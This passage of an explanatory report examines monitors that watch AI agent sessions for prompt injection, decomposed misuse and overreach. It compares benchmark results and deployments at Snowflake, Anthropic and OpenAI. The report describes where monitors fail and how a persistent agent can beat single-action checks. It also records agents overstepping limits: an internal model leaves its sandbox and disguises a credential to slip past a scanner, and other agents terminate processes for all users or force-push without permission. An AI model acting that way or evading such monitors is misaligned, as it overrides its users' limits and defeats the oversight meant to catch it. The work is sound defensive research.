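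AlignmentCheck looks at an attack's effect on the agent, so it doesn't need to recognise the attacker's wording. It does need useful reasoning or actions to read. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as experimental, but report that it prevented indirect injections better than earlier proposals in general scenarios. An earlier system they mention, Task Shield, also compares each action with the user's initial request.

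An older method makes the comparison inside the model. *Get my drift?* (2024) records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at two points. It takes one set after the model has read only the user's task, $x_{\text{pri}}$, and another after the model has read the full input $x$, including any documents. The difference is

$$\Delta = a(x) - a(x_{\text{pri}})$$

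where $a$ stands for the activations. A classifier learns to distinguish the differences caused by ordinary documents from those caused by documents with planted instructions. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

These methods suit prompt injection because the monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with the user's task. In the injection version of the payment example, the clerk asked only for a summary, so the monitor can flag a change to bank details without recognising it as fraud. The same comparison can catch overreach, such as an agent that merges supplier records when the user asked only for a list.

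The comparison fails when the user states the harmful goal, because the agent is doing what the user asked. In the harmful version of the payment example, the monitor could use either of two reference points:

- **The opening request.** The user first asked for a list of invoices, so the change at turn 3 is a departure from the task. But the honest clerk also began with that request, and would trigger the same flag.
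- **The latest request.** Now the reference point changes with every message. The user asks for a new account number and the agent enters it, so there is no departure in either session.

Activation differences have the same weakness. If the harmful goal is part of the user's task, it is already present in the first set of activations, so the difference doesn't isolate it.

An operator can partly fix this by adding its own rules to the reference point, since AlignmentCheck can look for departures from policy as well as from the user's goal. If the company's policy requires a second person to approve every new account number, the monitor could flag a change made without that approval. It would also flag a clerk who skipped the approval, but that clerk would have broken a real rule.

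### The cost of rereading

A monitor that rereads the whole session after every message can cost more to run than the agent. For a language model, most of the cost depends on the tokens it reads and writes. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one trace as

$$\text{Cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell(V_M(\tau_t)) + \kappa_{\text{out}} N_s \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell(o_t)$$

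Here $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token read and written, and $\ell$ is length in tokens. The monitor writes output $o_t$ at position $t$ and averages $N_s$ answers for each score. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers for most of their monitors.

Suppose a session has 100 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 1,500, and so on:

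$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 100) = 500 \times 5{,}050 = 2{,}525{,}000$$

That is about 50 times as many, and the second monitor's total grows with the square of the session's length. For a session of 200 messages, the first monitor reads 100,000 tokens and the second reads about 10 million.

An operator can reduce the number of tokens read by running the monitor less often. A monitor that runs after every tenth message reads 275,000 tokens, but it may catch a problem too late. In the 20-message payment example, it would run at messages 10 and 20, so if it missed the changed account number at message 10, its next chance would come after the payment. A better schedule would run the monitor just before any tool call that changes a record or sends money. The payment example has three such calls, at messages 9, 15 and 19. At 500 tokens per message, the monitor would read 21,500 tokens instead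 of 105,000.

Other methods keep the frequent checks but make each one cheaper. The following figures are for the 100-message session, with invented assumptions about prices, summary length and how many sessions need a closer look:

| Method | Approximate number of tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 2,525,000 read | Cost |
| Reread everything with caching | 50,000 new and 2,475,000 cached | Works only if the earlier text stays the same |
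| Keep a 1,000-token summary | 150,000 read and 100,000 written | May drop a detail that matters later |
| Screen once, then reread 5% of sessions in full | 52,500 read per session on average | The second stage never sees what the first stage misses |

**Caching** stores the model's computations for text it has already processed, so when the conversation grows, the model has to process only the new message in full. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, rereading everything costs as much as about 300,000 new tokens. The monitor still has access to the full history, so it loses no evidence. But caching works only if the earlier text stays the same and in the same order. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, or the monitor's prompt puts the newest action before the history, the model has to process the text again.

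**Summaries** reduce reading most in long sessions, because the monitor reads a short record and the latest message instead of the whole history. But the summary has to be written before anyone knows which details will matter. At turn 3 of the payment example, "updated a supplier's record" would be a fair summary, but it omits the supplier's name and the change of account number. At turn 6, the monitor would then have no reason to connect the update with the payment. MAGE's decline on long contexts suggests that this can be a serious problem. TRACE avoids it by giving the reader the original trace as well as the compressed record, so it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

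A summary can also make harmless sessions look suspicious. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one model role read the untrusted content and summarized it for another, which gave the verdict. The monitor gave about a quarter of the harmless sessions in their decomposition data the highest possible suspicion score. A check suggested that the summary had primed the second role to expect harm. Another design, extract-and-evaluate, uses one model call to select quotations from the trace and another to score them. Quotations preserve the original wording, and this monitor kept its false-positive rate within the 10% limit. However, it needs two model calls for each agent message, so it isn't necessarily cheaper.

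**Two-stage screening** runs a monitor that uses little compute on every session, then a more capable one on the few sessions the first flags. The second monitor can clear many false alarms, but it can't catch harmful sessions that the first one missed. If the first monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and the second confirms 95% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%.

What the first stage checks for also matters. An ordinary message filter would never send the payment example to the second monitor, but a topic rule that only reports changes to bank details would. The first stage could also be a small model that rereads the history. This seems to work for decomposition, where sequential monitors in Pramod and colleagues' tests kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. For injection, the AUC of the version that judges the agent's actions fell from 0.98 with a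 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest one. A small first stage would therefore save money but miss more injected goals.

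## How well session monitors perform in controlled tests

Researchers compare monitor designs fairly by running them on the same recorded sessions, each labeled as harmful or harmless. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues does this for both decomposition attacks and prompt injection. The best monitors distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones well for both types of attack, but they are much worse at flagging a decomposition attack at the right moment.

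### The test sessions

The benchmark has 6,219 traces in four parts:

| Part | Traces | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones |
| Decomposition with interruptions | 582 | Harmful sessions with harmless requests mixed in |
| Refusal twins | 1,644 | Copies of harmful sessions that end early because the agent refuses |
| Injection | 2,828 | 1,881 sessions in which the agent obeys a planted instruction and 947 in which it doesn't |

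The user requests in the decomposition sessions come from DecomposedHarm, the dataset built to test sequential monitors. Google's Gemma 4 wrote everything else, including the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, and no real tools ran. The main sessions average about 30 messages. For the version with interruptions, the researchers inserted a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones, which raised the average to 42 messages.

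The injection sessions start from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work and some of the material they read contains planted instructions. The researchers cut each run at the tool result with the planted instruction and had Gemma write several continuations. In the harmful ones, the agent carries out the instruction, then either finishes or abandons the user's task. In the harmless ones, which also contain the attack, the agent rejects the instruction and finishes the task.

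Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose models with different prompts and views of the trace, and three used guard models. Most of the prompted monitors rated each message they judged five times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ratings were averaged. The researchers then looked for thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

Some monitors have no threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless sessions. If a monitor gives 30% of harmless sessions the highest possible score, even the strictest threshold will flag that 30%. A 10% limit is already loose, and many monitors could not meet a tighter one. At a 2% limit, five of the six main results for Gemma had no usable threshold.

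### Results for the Gemma monitors

The table shows six of the configurations with Gemma as the monitor. "In window" is the share of harmful sessions whose first flag falls inside the harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to harm until it executes the goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition AUC | Recall | In window | Injection AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
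| Current agent message; judges the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Full history; judges the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Full history; judges the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations from the history (extract-and-evaluate) | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| User and tool messages; judges the requests | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 | – | – |
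| Same prompt with agent messages added; judges the action | 0.911 | 93.7% | 34.2% | 0.852 | 73.2% | 62.2% |

A dash means no threshold kept the false-positive rate within 10%. On injection, the lowest false-positive rate was 63% for the full-history monitor that judges intent and 86% for the one that reads only user and tool messages.

### Why one message is often enough on decomposition

The monitor given only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90 because many of the steps, such as sending a phishing email, look harmful even without context. In 636 of the 1,059 harmful sessions with timing labels, the agent committed to something harmful before it committed to the final goal.

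This is partly due to how Pramod and colleagues built the sessions. They showed Gemma the attacker's goal while it wrote the agent's side, so that it would interpret ambiguous requests correctly, but Gemma sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for the harmful step. A real agent would not know the goal, and an attacker would try to keep each action as routine as those in the payment example. The 0.90 is therefore probably too high for careful attacks.

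The researchers checked whether showing Gemma the goal had made the sessions easier to detect. They regenerated 50 harmful sessions without showing it the goal, and one monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. But this monitor judges the intent of the tasks, and 34 of its 40 first flags were on user messages, which were identical in both versions. The check therefore provides little evidence about monitors that judge the agent's own messages.

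Reading the full history still improves detection. At the 10% budget, the monitor that read only the current message missed about 22% of harmful decompositions, while the two that read the full history missed 4% to 6%. All nine models that ran both designs had a higher AUC with the full history. The harmless interruptions lowered recall by only one to five percentage points.

### Why judging the requests fails on injection

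The full-history monitor that judges intent had the highest AUC in the table on decomposition, but it was close to chance on injection, where every session contains a malicious instruction and only the agent's response differs. Judging the agent's action instead solved this problem, and the AUC on decomposition fell only from 0.960 to 0.952, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

The last two rows of the table show the same effect with a different prompt. Adding the agent's messages and asking about its latest action raised the AUC on injection from 0.511 to 0.852. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the same change raised it from 0.617 to 0.987.

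The failure results partly from the benchmark counting a session as harmless if the agent rejected a planted instruction. A security team may still want to know about the instruction, because the next agent might follow it. Many of these "false positives" would therefore be useful to the team. But a monitor that can stop sessions would interrupt a lot of legitimate work if it reacted to every attack the agent had already resisted.

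The design that reads the full history and judges the agent's action also works with other models. The decomposition figures below exclude interrupted sessions.

| Monitor model | Decomposition AUC | Recall | Injection AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.964 | 96.9% | 0.992 | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.966 | 96.1% | 0.976 | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.966 | 93.6% | 0.943 | 79.3% |
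| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.946 | 54.9% | 0.982 | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.901 | 77.9% | 0.814 | 46.3% |

Claude Haiku's low recall on decomposition is mostly due to its coarse scores. It gave each message a single whole-number score instead of an average of five scores. A threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless sessions, which exceeded the allowed false-positive rate, so the researchers had to use 10. That threshold flagged no harmless sessions but missed almost half of the harmful ones. Haiku's AUC of 0.946 shows that it ranked the sessions about as well as the other monitors did. The researchers also tested Haiku on only a quarter of the data.

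### Why flags on decomposition come too early

The best Gemma monitor placed its first flag inside the harm window in only half of the harmful decompositions, partly because a threshold that gives high recall tends to flag sessions early. Suppose a monitor scores the payment example 4 when the agent lists the large invoices, 7 when it changes the account number and 9 when it releases the payment. A threshold of 4 flags the session before anything harmful has happened. A threshold of 7 flags it in time, but could miss another theft in which no score rises above 6.

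The 49.5% is also optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold using the same sessions on which they reported the results, and could pick one threshold for recall and another for timing. An operator has to set one threshold in advance. The researchers simulated this by setting it on 58 harmless sessions and testing the monitors on the rest:

| Gemma monitor | In window | Early | Late | Never flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
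|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-and-evaluate | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Current agent message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Full history, agent's action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Full history, intent of the tasks | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

Recall holds up well under this stricter test, but timing doesn't. The full-history monitor that judges actions has worse timing than the much simpler one that sees only the current message. The simpler monitor also did better on average over 500 random choices of calibration sessions, placing its first flag in the window in 32.7% of harmful sessions, compared with 26.0% for the full-history monitor. This is probably because a monitor with the history detects a suspicious pattern while the agent is still preparing, whereas one without it reacts only when a single message looks bad.

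Early flags can be justified. The researchers examined 21 flags that three monitors raised more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was clearly unjustified. The monitor that judges the intent of the tasks is also at a disadvantage because it often flags the user's request just before the agent acts on it. Counting only its scores on agent messages raised its share in the window from 16.6% to 41.0%.

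How much early flagging matters depends on what happens after a flag. These early flags are all in harmful sessions, so they don't interrupt honest users, and the false-positive rate already measures how often that happens. If a human reviews the flag, a drafted phishing email may be a good reason to look more closely. But if the monitor stops the session automatically, it acts on preparation that could still have an innocent explanation.

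Flagging at the right time is much easier with injection, where the harm usually comes directly after the planted instruction. Even with the threshold set in advance, the monitor that judges actions with the full history raised its first flag within the window in 94.0% of harmful sessions.

### Why monitors flag sessions in which the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues made three "refusal twins", versions in which the agent refuses, from each of 548 harmful sessions. The clearest test is the twin in which the agent refuses at what would have been its first harmful step. Any flag on that twin counts as a false positive.

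With Gemma, the monitor that sees only the current message flagged 28% of these twins, and the one that judges actions with the full history flagged 47%. Both figures are far above the 10% budget. The monitors raised these flags while the agent was helping with preparation, but both gave its later refusal the lowest score.

The full-history monitor that judges intent flagged about 95% of the twins, but it also gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A refusal often names the harm the agent suspects, such as fraud, and the monitor can treat this as evidence of malicious intent. In a session like the payment example, an agent might write "I can't release this payment because it looks like a theft", and the monitor would raise its score even though the agent had prevented the loss.

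Monitors that evaluate actions can distinguish obedience from refusal in direct comparisons. In a related test of 582 pairs, Gemma scored the harmful action higher than the refusal in 561 pairs and the same in the other 21. It still flagged 79% of the sessions that ended in refusal, because an earlier message had already reached the threshold. A monitor that reports only its first flag cannot withdraw it when the agent refuses.

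Flagging a refusal twin also does less harm than flagging an honest clerk's session, since the user in the twin was pursuing a harmful goal. An operator who wants to find dangerous users may welcome the flag. Some of the twins rely on outdated labels. After building them, the researchers relabelled the harmful sessions, and the label for the first harmful step moved in 294 of the 548. In 42 others, no step was labelled harmful any more.

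### Guard models on the same traces

The guard models did better on decomposition than you would expect from their harm categories. Each guard was given the conversation up to the message it was judging, and its score was the probability it assigned to "unsafe". The decomposition results again exclude the sessions with interruptions.

| Guard | Decomposition AUC | Recall | In window | Injection AUC | Recall | In window |
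|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 41.6% | 0.803 | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy list | 0.928 | 89.5% | 45.9% | 0.802 | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 69.3% | 26.8% | 0.634 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

On the same decomposition sessions, Gemma performed about as well as Llama Guard when given only the current message, with an AUC of 0.909. Many of these sessions contain phishing, stolen passwords and other material that a content filter can recognise. Llama Guard might not catch the payment example, which has none of those signs.

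All three did worse on injection. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with a policy list written for the benchmark barely changed its AUC there. Guards accept only alternating user and assistant messages, so Pramod and colleagues had to merge tool results into this pattern. They also tested whether this format was responsible for the worse results, but keeping each message separate did not help.

Qwen3Guard's results here look much better than its F1 of around 20 on other agent benchmarks, probably in part because the researchers chose a threshold for its probabilities instead of using its verdicts. A guard can rank harmful sessions above harmless ones and still label most of the harmful ones safe. An operator using such a guard on agent sessions should therefore set the threshold using real traffic instead of accepting the default.

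### TraceSafe: tests on individual tool calls

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark to test whether guardrails could spot a particular fault in a multi-step series of tool calls before the faulty call ran.

The researchers started with harmless traces from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools, and kept only those in which the agent had done everything correctly. A program then introduced one fault at a chosen step and cut the trace there. A language model sometimes supplied a detail, such as a plausible false value, but fixed code made the change. They therefore knew what was wrong and where, without asking a model to judge.

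The benchmark has 90 traces for each of 12 risk types, plus harmless originals. Two types involve prompt injection, and three involve leaks of private data, such as passing a system password to a weather tool. Five cover errors such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, and two involve misleading or outdated tools, such as one named "delete_user" whose description says it adds a user. These last seven types are operational faults that needn't serve an unwanted goal.

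The researchers tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails. In the simplest test, the model labels a trace safe or unsafe, with or without a list of the risks. In another, it labels the trace harmless or assigns it to one of the four risk groups.

| Model | Test | Unsafe traces correct | Harmless traces correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | Safe or unsafe, no list | 13.6% | 97.5% |
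| Granite Guardian 8B | Safe or unsafe, no list | 7.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe, no list | 92.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe, with list | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safe or unsafe, with list | 92.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Five classes | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The unsafe column shows the average score across the 12 risk types. The paper's own averages differ in many rows (for example, 86.4% for GPT-5 mini without the list), apparently because they include the harmless traces.

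The specialised guards labelled nearly everything safe, while the general-purpose models labelled nearly everything unsafe. Neither group is useful for deciding whether to block a tool call. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail fell between them, but wrongly flagged 36% of harmless traces when given the list of risks. The result doesn't show which of Bedrock's filters was responsible.

Qwen3-14B did much better when asked for a risk group, and Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that detailed categories guide a model better than a vague question about safety. But only models in the Qwen3 family made large gains. The open model gpt-oss-120b was less accurate on both unsafe and harmless traces when it had to choose among the five classes than when it was given the list but only had to decide between safe and unsafe. An operator would have to test this method on the model it plans to use.

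Performance on TraceSafe had a correlation of about 0.8 with skill at reading structured data, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, was only 0.05. Chen, Huang and colleagues infer that a guard has to understand the format of tool calls before it can judge their safety. This is plausible, but the choice of risks probably strengthens the first correlation, since risks such as a missing data type or a nonexistent tool are mainly problems of structure.

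Models were more accurate on traces with 15 or more steps than on traces with five. The researchers suggest this is because long traces contain more of the agent's behaviour relative to the fixed descriptions of its tools. However, each unsafe trace ends at the fault, so the models never had to find a bad step in the middle of a long session. The result therefore doesn't show that a monitor would detect a changed bank account 50 steps after the change.

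### Where the two benchmarks agree

Both benchmarks suggest that guards trained on harmful text don't reliably detect harmful actions. In TraceSafe, Llama Guard caught every trace that leaked a user's personal information, a harm its categories cover, but only 2.4% of traces with an instruction planted in a tool result (prompt injection). Guards also performed worst on prompt injection in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

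Instructions to a general-purpose model also have a large effect in both sets of tests. Asking about the agent's action instead of the conversation's intent made one design useful for detecting injection, and asking for a risk group made Qwen3-14B useful on TraceSafe. Model size has a less consistent effect. Within Alibaba's model families, larger monitors were clearly better at detecting injection in Pramod and colleagues' tests, but TraceSafe found no steady improvement with size.

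TraceSafe and the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues define harm differently, so their injection scores are not comparable. TraceSafe counts a trace as unsafe when a tool result contains a planted instruction, while Pramod and colleagues count it as harmful only if the agent obeys the instruction. A monitor that flagged every planted instruction would get a perfect score on that part of TraceSafe but do no better than guessing on the other benchmark. This explains how GPT-5 mini could catch all of TraceSafe's planted instructions in tool results even though monitors that judge intent fail on the other benchmark.

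### How far the results carry over to real sessions

Gemma wrote most of the text in Pramod and colleagues' traces. Monitors from other companies also performed well, so it is unlikely that Gemma is just recognising its own writing, but all the monitors could be benefiting from patterns in Gemma's text that don't appear in real agents' text. TraceSafe's traces are closer to real tool use, but their faults are artificial.

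Labelling errors affect the timing results more than the AUC figures. Language models chose the start of the harm window in the decomposition sessions, and two models often disagreed about whether a step was harmful, so small differences in timing mean little. AUC depends only on whether a whole session is labelled harmful, and that label comes mainly from how the researchers built the session.

Neither benchmark's main tests include an attacker who adapts to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues' injection sessions all use one style of attack, in which the planted message is presented as coming from the user. Their decomposition requests were fixed before any monitor read them. A real payment thief could see which sessions the company stops and try again with more routine requests. Pramod and colleagues accept that good scores on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would detect someone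 trying to evade it.

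## False alarms and results from deployed session monitors

Researchers deliberately include many harmful sessions in benchmarks, but such sessions are presumably rare in a company's ordinary traffic. A false-positive rate that looks low in a test can therefore produce many more false alarms than real ones in deployment. Few operators have published results from real use, and those results usually omit recall.

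### How errors add up over a session

Suppose a message filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags a harmless session of $n$ messages at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 39% of harmless 50-message sessions and 87% of harmless 200-message sessions. To keep the rate for 50-message sessions to 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 5,000.

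In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A security engineer whose work resembles hacking might trigger the filter ten times in one session, while an accountant never triggers it. Clustering doesn't change the total number of false alarms, but it lowers the share of harmless sessions that are flagged and means a few people get most of the false alarms.

A session monitor that rereads the trace after every message also has many chances to make a mistake. But its judgements are correlated because it reads mostly the same text each time, so the formula would overestimate the risk of a false alarm. It is better to measure the false-positive rate per session directly, as Pramod and colleagues did.

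Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check individual tool calls. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but doesn't report how many of the blocks were correct.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate per session, then

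$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of those. A million sessions then include 100 harmful ones, and the results depend heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | about 1 in 1,050 |
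| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | about 1 in 11.5 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The top row uses the 10% limit from Pramod and colleagues' tests. That limit is fine for comparing monitors, but reviewing 100,000 alarms to find 95 harmful sessions would be impractical for a company.

Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching all 100 harmful sessions instead of 95 would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate while still catching 95 would raise precision to 16%.

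An operator can also improve precision by monitoring only riskier sessions, such as those that change a supplier's bank details. If one in 100 of those sessions were harmful, about nine in ten flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The false-positive rate might be higher in those sessions, though, because honest changes to bank details look more like theft than most office work does.

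### Snowflake's detector

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published two posts about monitoring the agents its staff use. The posts cover different risks and data, so their figures can't be combined.

In its post on Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD), Snowflake describes a detector for both overreach and deliberate misuse. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and breaches of company policy. The detector has two stages:

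1. A small, fast model screens each trace and passes on any that look dangerous.
2. A more capable reasoning model assesses the flagged traces with extra context, such as the person's role and what the company has authorised them to do.

Software removes sensitive details such as access keys and user identities from the traces. Both stages return a decision with supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

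Snowflake ran DAAD for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security by attacking it. DAAD initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts after accounting for what they had permission to test.

Another trial covered about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, who served as a control group. DAAD flagged three people. In one case, Snowflake confirmed that an agent had gone beyond its task and terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary software development that resembled network enumeration (mapping the machines on a network, as an attacker might).

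These trials show that the detector can avoid false alarms during legitimate work, but they don't measure how often it catches harmful sessions. A detector that cleared everything would also have issued no alerts about the security testers. Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace, including those DAAD had cleared, and referred disagreements to people. That review could have produced an estimate of missed cases, but the post doesn't include one.

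DAAD now processes about 18,000 internal traces a day and flags fewer than 36 of them (0.2%). If harmful traces are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.2%, because false alarms are only some of the flagged traces. Recall in deployment is unknown. Snowflake plans to sell the detector as part of a product called Cortex AI Gateway, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

The other post describes a detector that looks mainly for users who misuse agents for cyberattacks. Snowflake applied it to a fixed set of internal data, then reviewed the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes in 610 flagged sessions.

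| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

About one flag in 29 was a confirmed detection. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8%. The harmless sessions included security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve many of the same technical steps as an attack. Snowflake also found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context.

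Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production. Its reviewers used a conservative standard and examined only sessions that the detector had flagged. Recall can't be estimated from flagged sessions alone, and readers can't calculate a false-positive rate either, because Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened to produce the 610 flags.

The same post gives an accuracy figure of 98.2% when discussing plans to use faster models, but doesn't describe the test data. Accuracy means little when harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

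Technical failures can also make a detector look better than it is. If software treats a crashed check as a harmless result, the flag rate falls while harmful sessions go undetected. In Snowflake's design, the system records model errors and malformed outputs as failures and must resolve them before a run can finish.

### How authorisation data reduces false alarms

Authorisation data can separate sessions that look the same in the trace. In the earlier payment example, the odds of theft after the monitor had read the trace were 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Suppose the company also records approved bank-account changes in a log that employees can't edit. In this invented case, the log contains an approval for 98% of honest changes and 5% of thefts.

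| Approval record | Calculation | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Present | $20 \times \frac{0.05}{0.98} : 999 \approx 1 : 999$ | 0.1% |
| Absent | $20 \times \frac{0.95}{0.02} : 999 = 950 : 999$ | 49% |

The monitor can now ignore almost all of the honest clerks while treating a change without approval as a serious warning.

A person's role is weaker evidence of authorization than a specific approval. A monitor that relied on job titles could overlook misconduct by a dishonest security tester, so the monitor also needs the written scope of the test.

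Models can also misread genuine permission. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had failed to block. In most of them, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a project's history, although the user hadn't mentioned force-pushing.

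Better context can also help a monitor catch more harmful actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a separate set that Anthropic never saw.

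### OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model

OpenAI added a session monitor after the incidents described earlier, in which an internal model left its sandbox to publish results and disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such barriers. OpenAI reports that its existing tests had not revealed the internal model's behaviour, so it paused access to that model.

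A persistent model can defeat checks on single actions by trying different steps until some pass. The full trace of the credential case contained much clearer evidence, because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. That attempt should be easier to detect than the payment theft, where the user never states a purpose.

The new monitor reads the trace as it grows and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false. This works for overreach because an honest user knows what they asked for. But in the harmful version of the payment example, the user is the thief and would let the session continue, so the alert would have to go to someone else, such as the manager of the accounts department.

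OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and that all those they missed were low severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the recall or the false-positive rate.

The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, because its choices vary and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. The environments came from known incidents, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour or about false alarms during ordinary work.

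The severity judgements are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. Snowflake's one confirmed case in its trial with engineers was similar, except that the agent succeeded. Such a miss could be called minor based on what the command did, but not necessarily based on what it could have done.

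OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but the report depends partly on the monitor detecting any circumvention.

### The cost of interruptions

A false alarm is more disruptive if the system stops the whole session. With OpenAI's monitor, an agent that triggers a false alarm overnight might sit idle until someone reviews it in the morning. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

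Claude Code's auto mode blocks only the suspicious action and tells the agent why. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person to step in, or ends the session if nobody is available.

Auto mode also uses two stages. A fast filter decides first, then the same model reconsiders anything it flagged, using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's results for each stage show the effect of trying to avoid false alarms, though the rates are for individual actions, not whole sessions.

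| Auto-mode stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions of both kinds. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 real examples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Snowflake's detector has a similar second stage, which could also clear some harmful sessions, but Snowflake doesn't report in its posts how often this happens.

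A retry does little harm in most coding work. In the payment example, a wrongly blocked payment might reach an honest supplier late, and the agent may have no other acceptable way to pay. The company might accept more delays for large payments to new accounts, where a missed theft would be expensive, than for small payments to accounts it has used for years.

### Reviewer time and attention

If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each flag, a false-positive rate of 10% would create about 167 hours of work a day, while a rate of 0.1% would create less than two. Snowflake had fewer than 36 flags a day, which would take less than six hours to check at the same speed. Its review of 610 sessions would have taken about 100 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed detection. Checks may take longer than ten minutes if the reviewer has to look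 up permissions and contact people.

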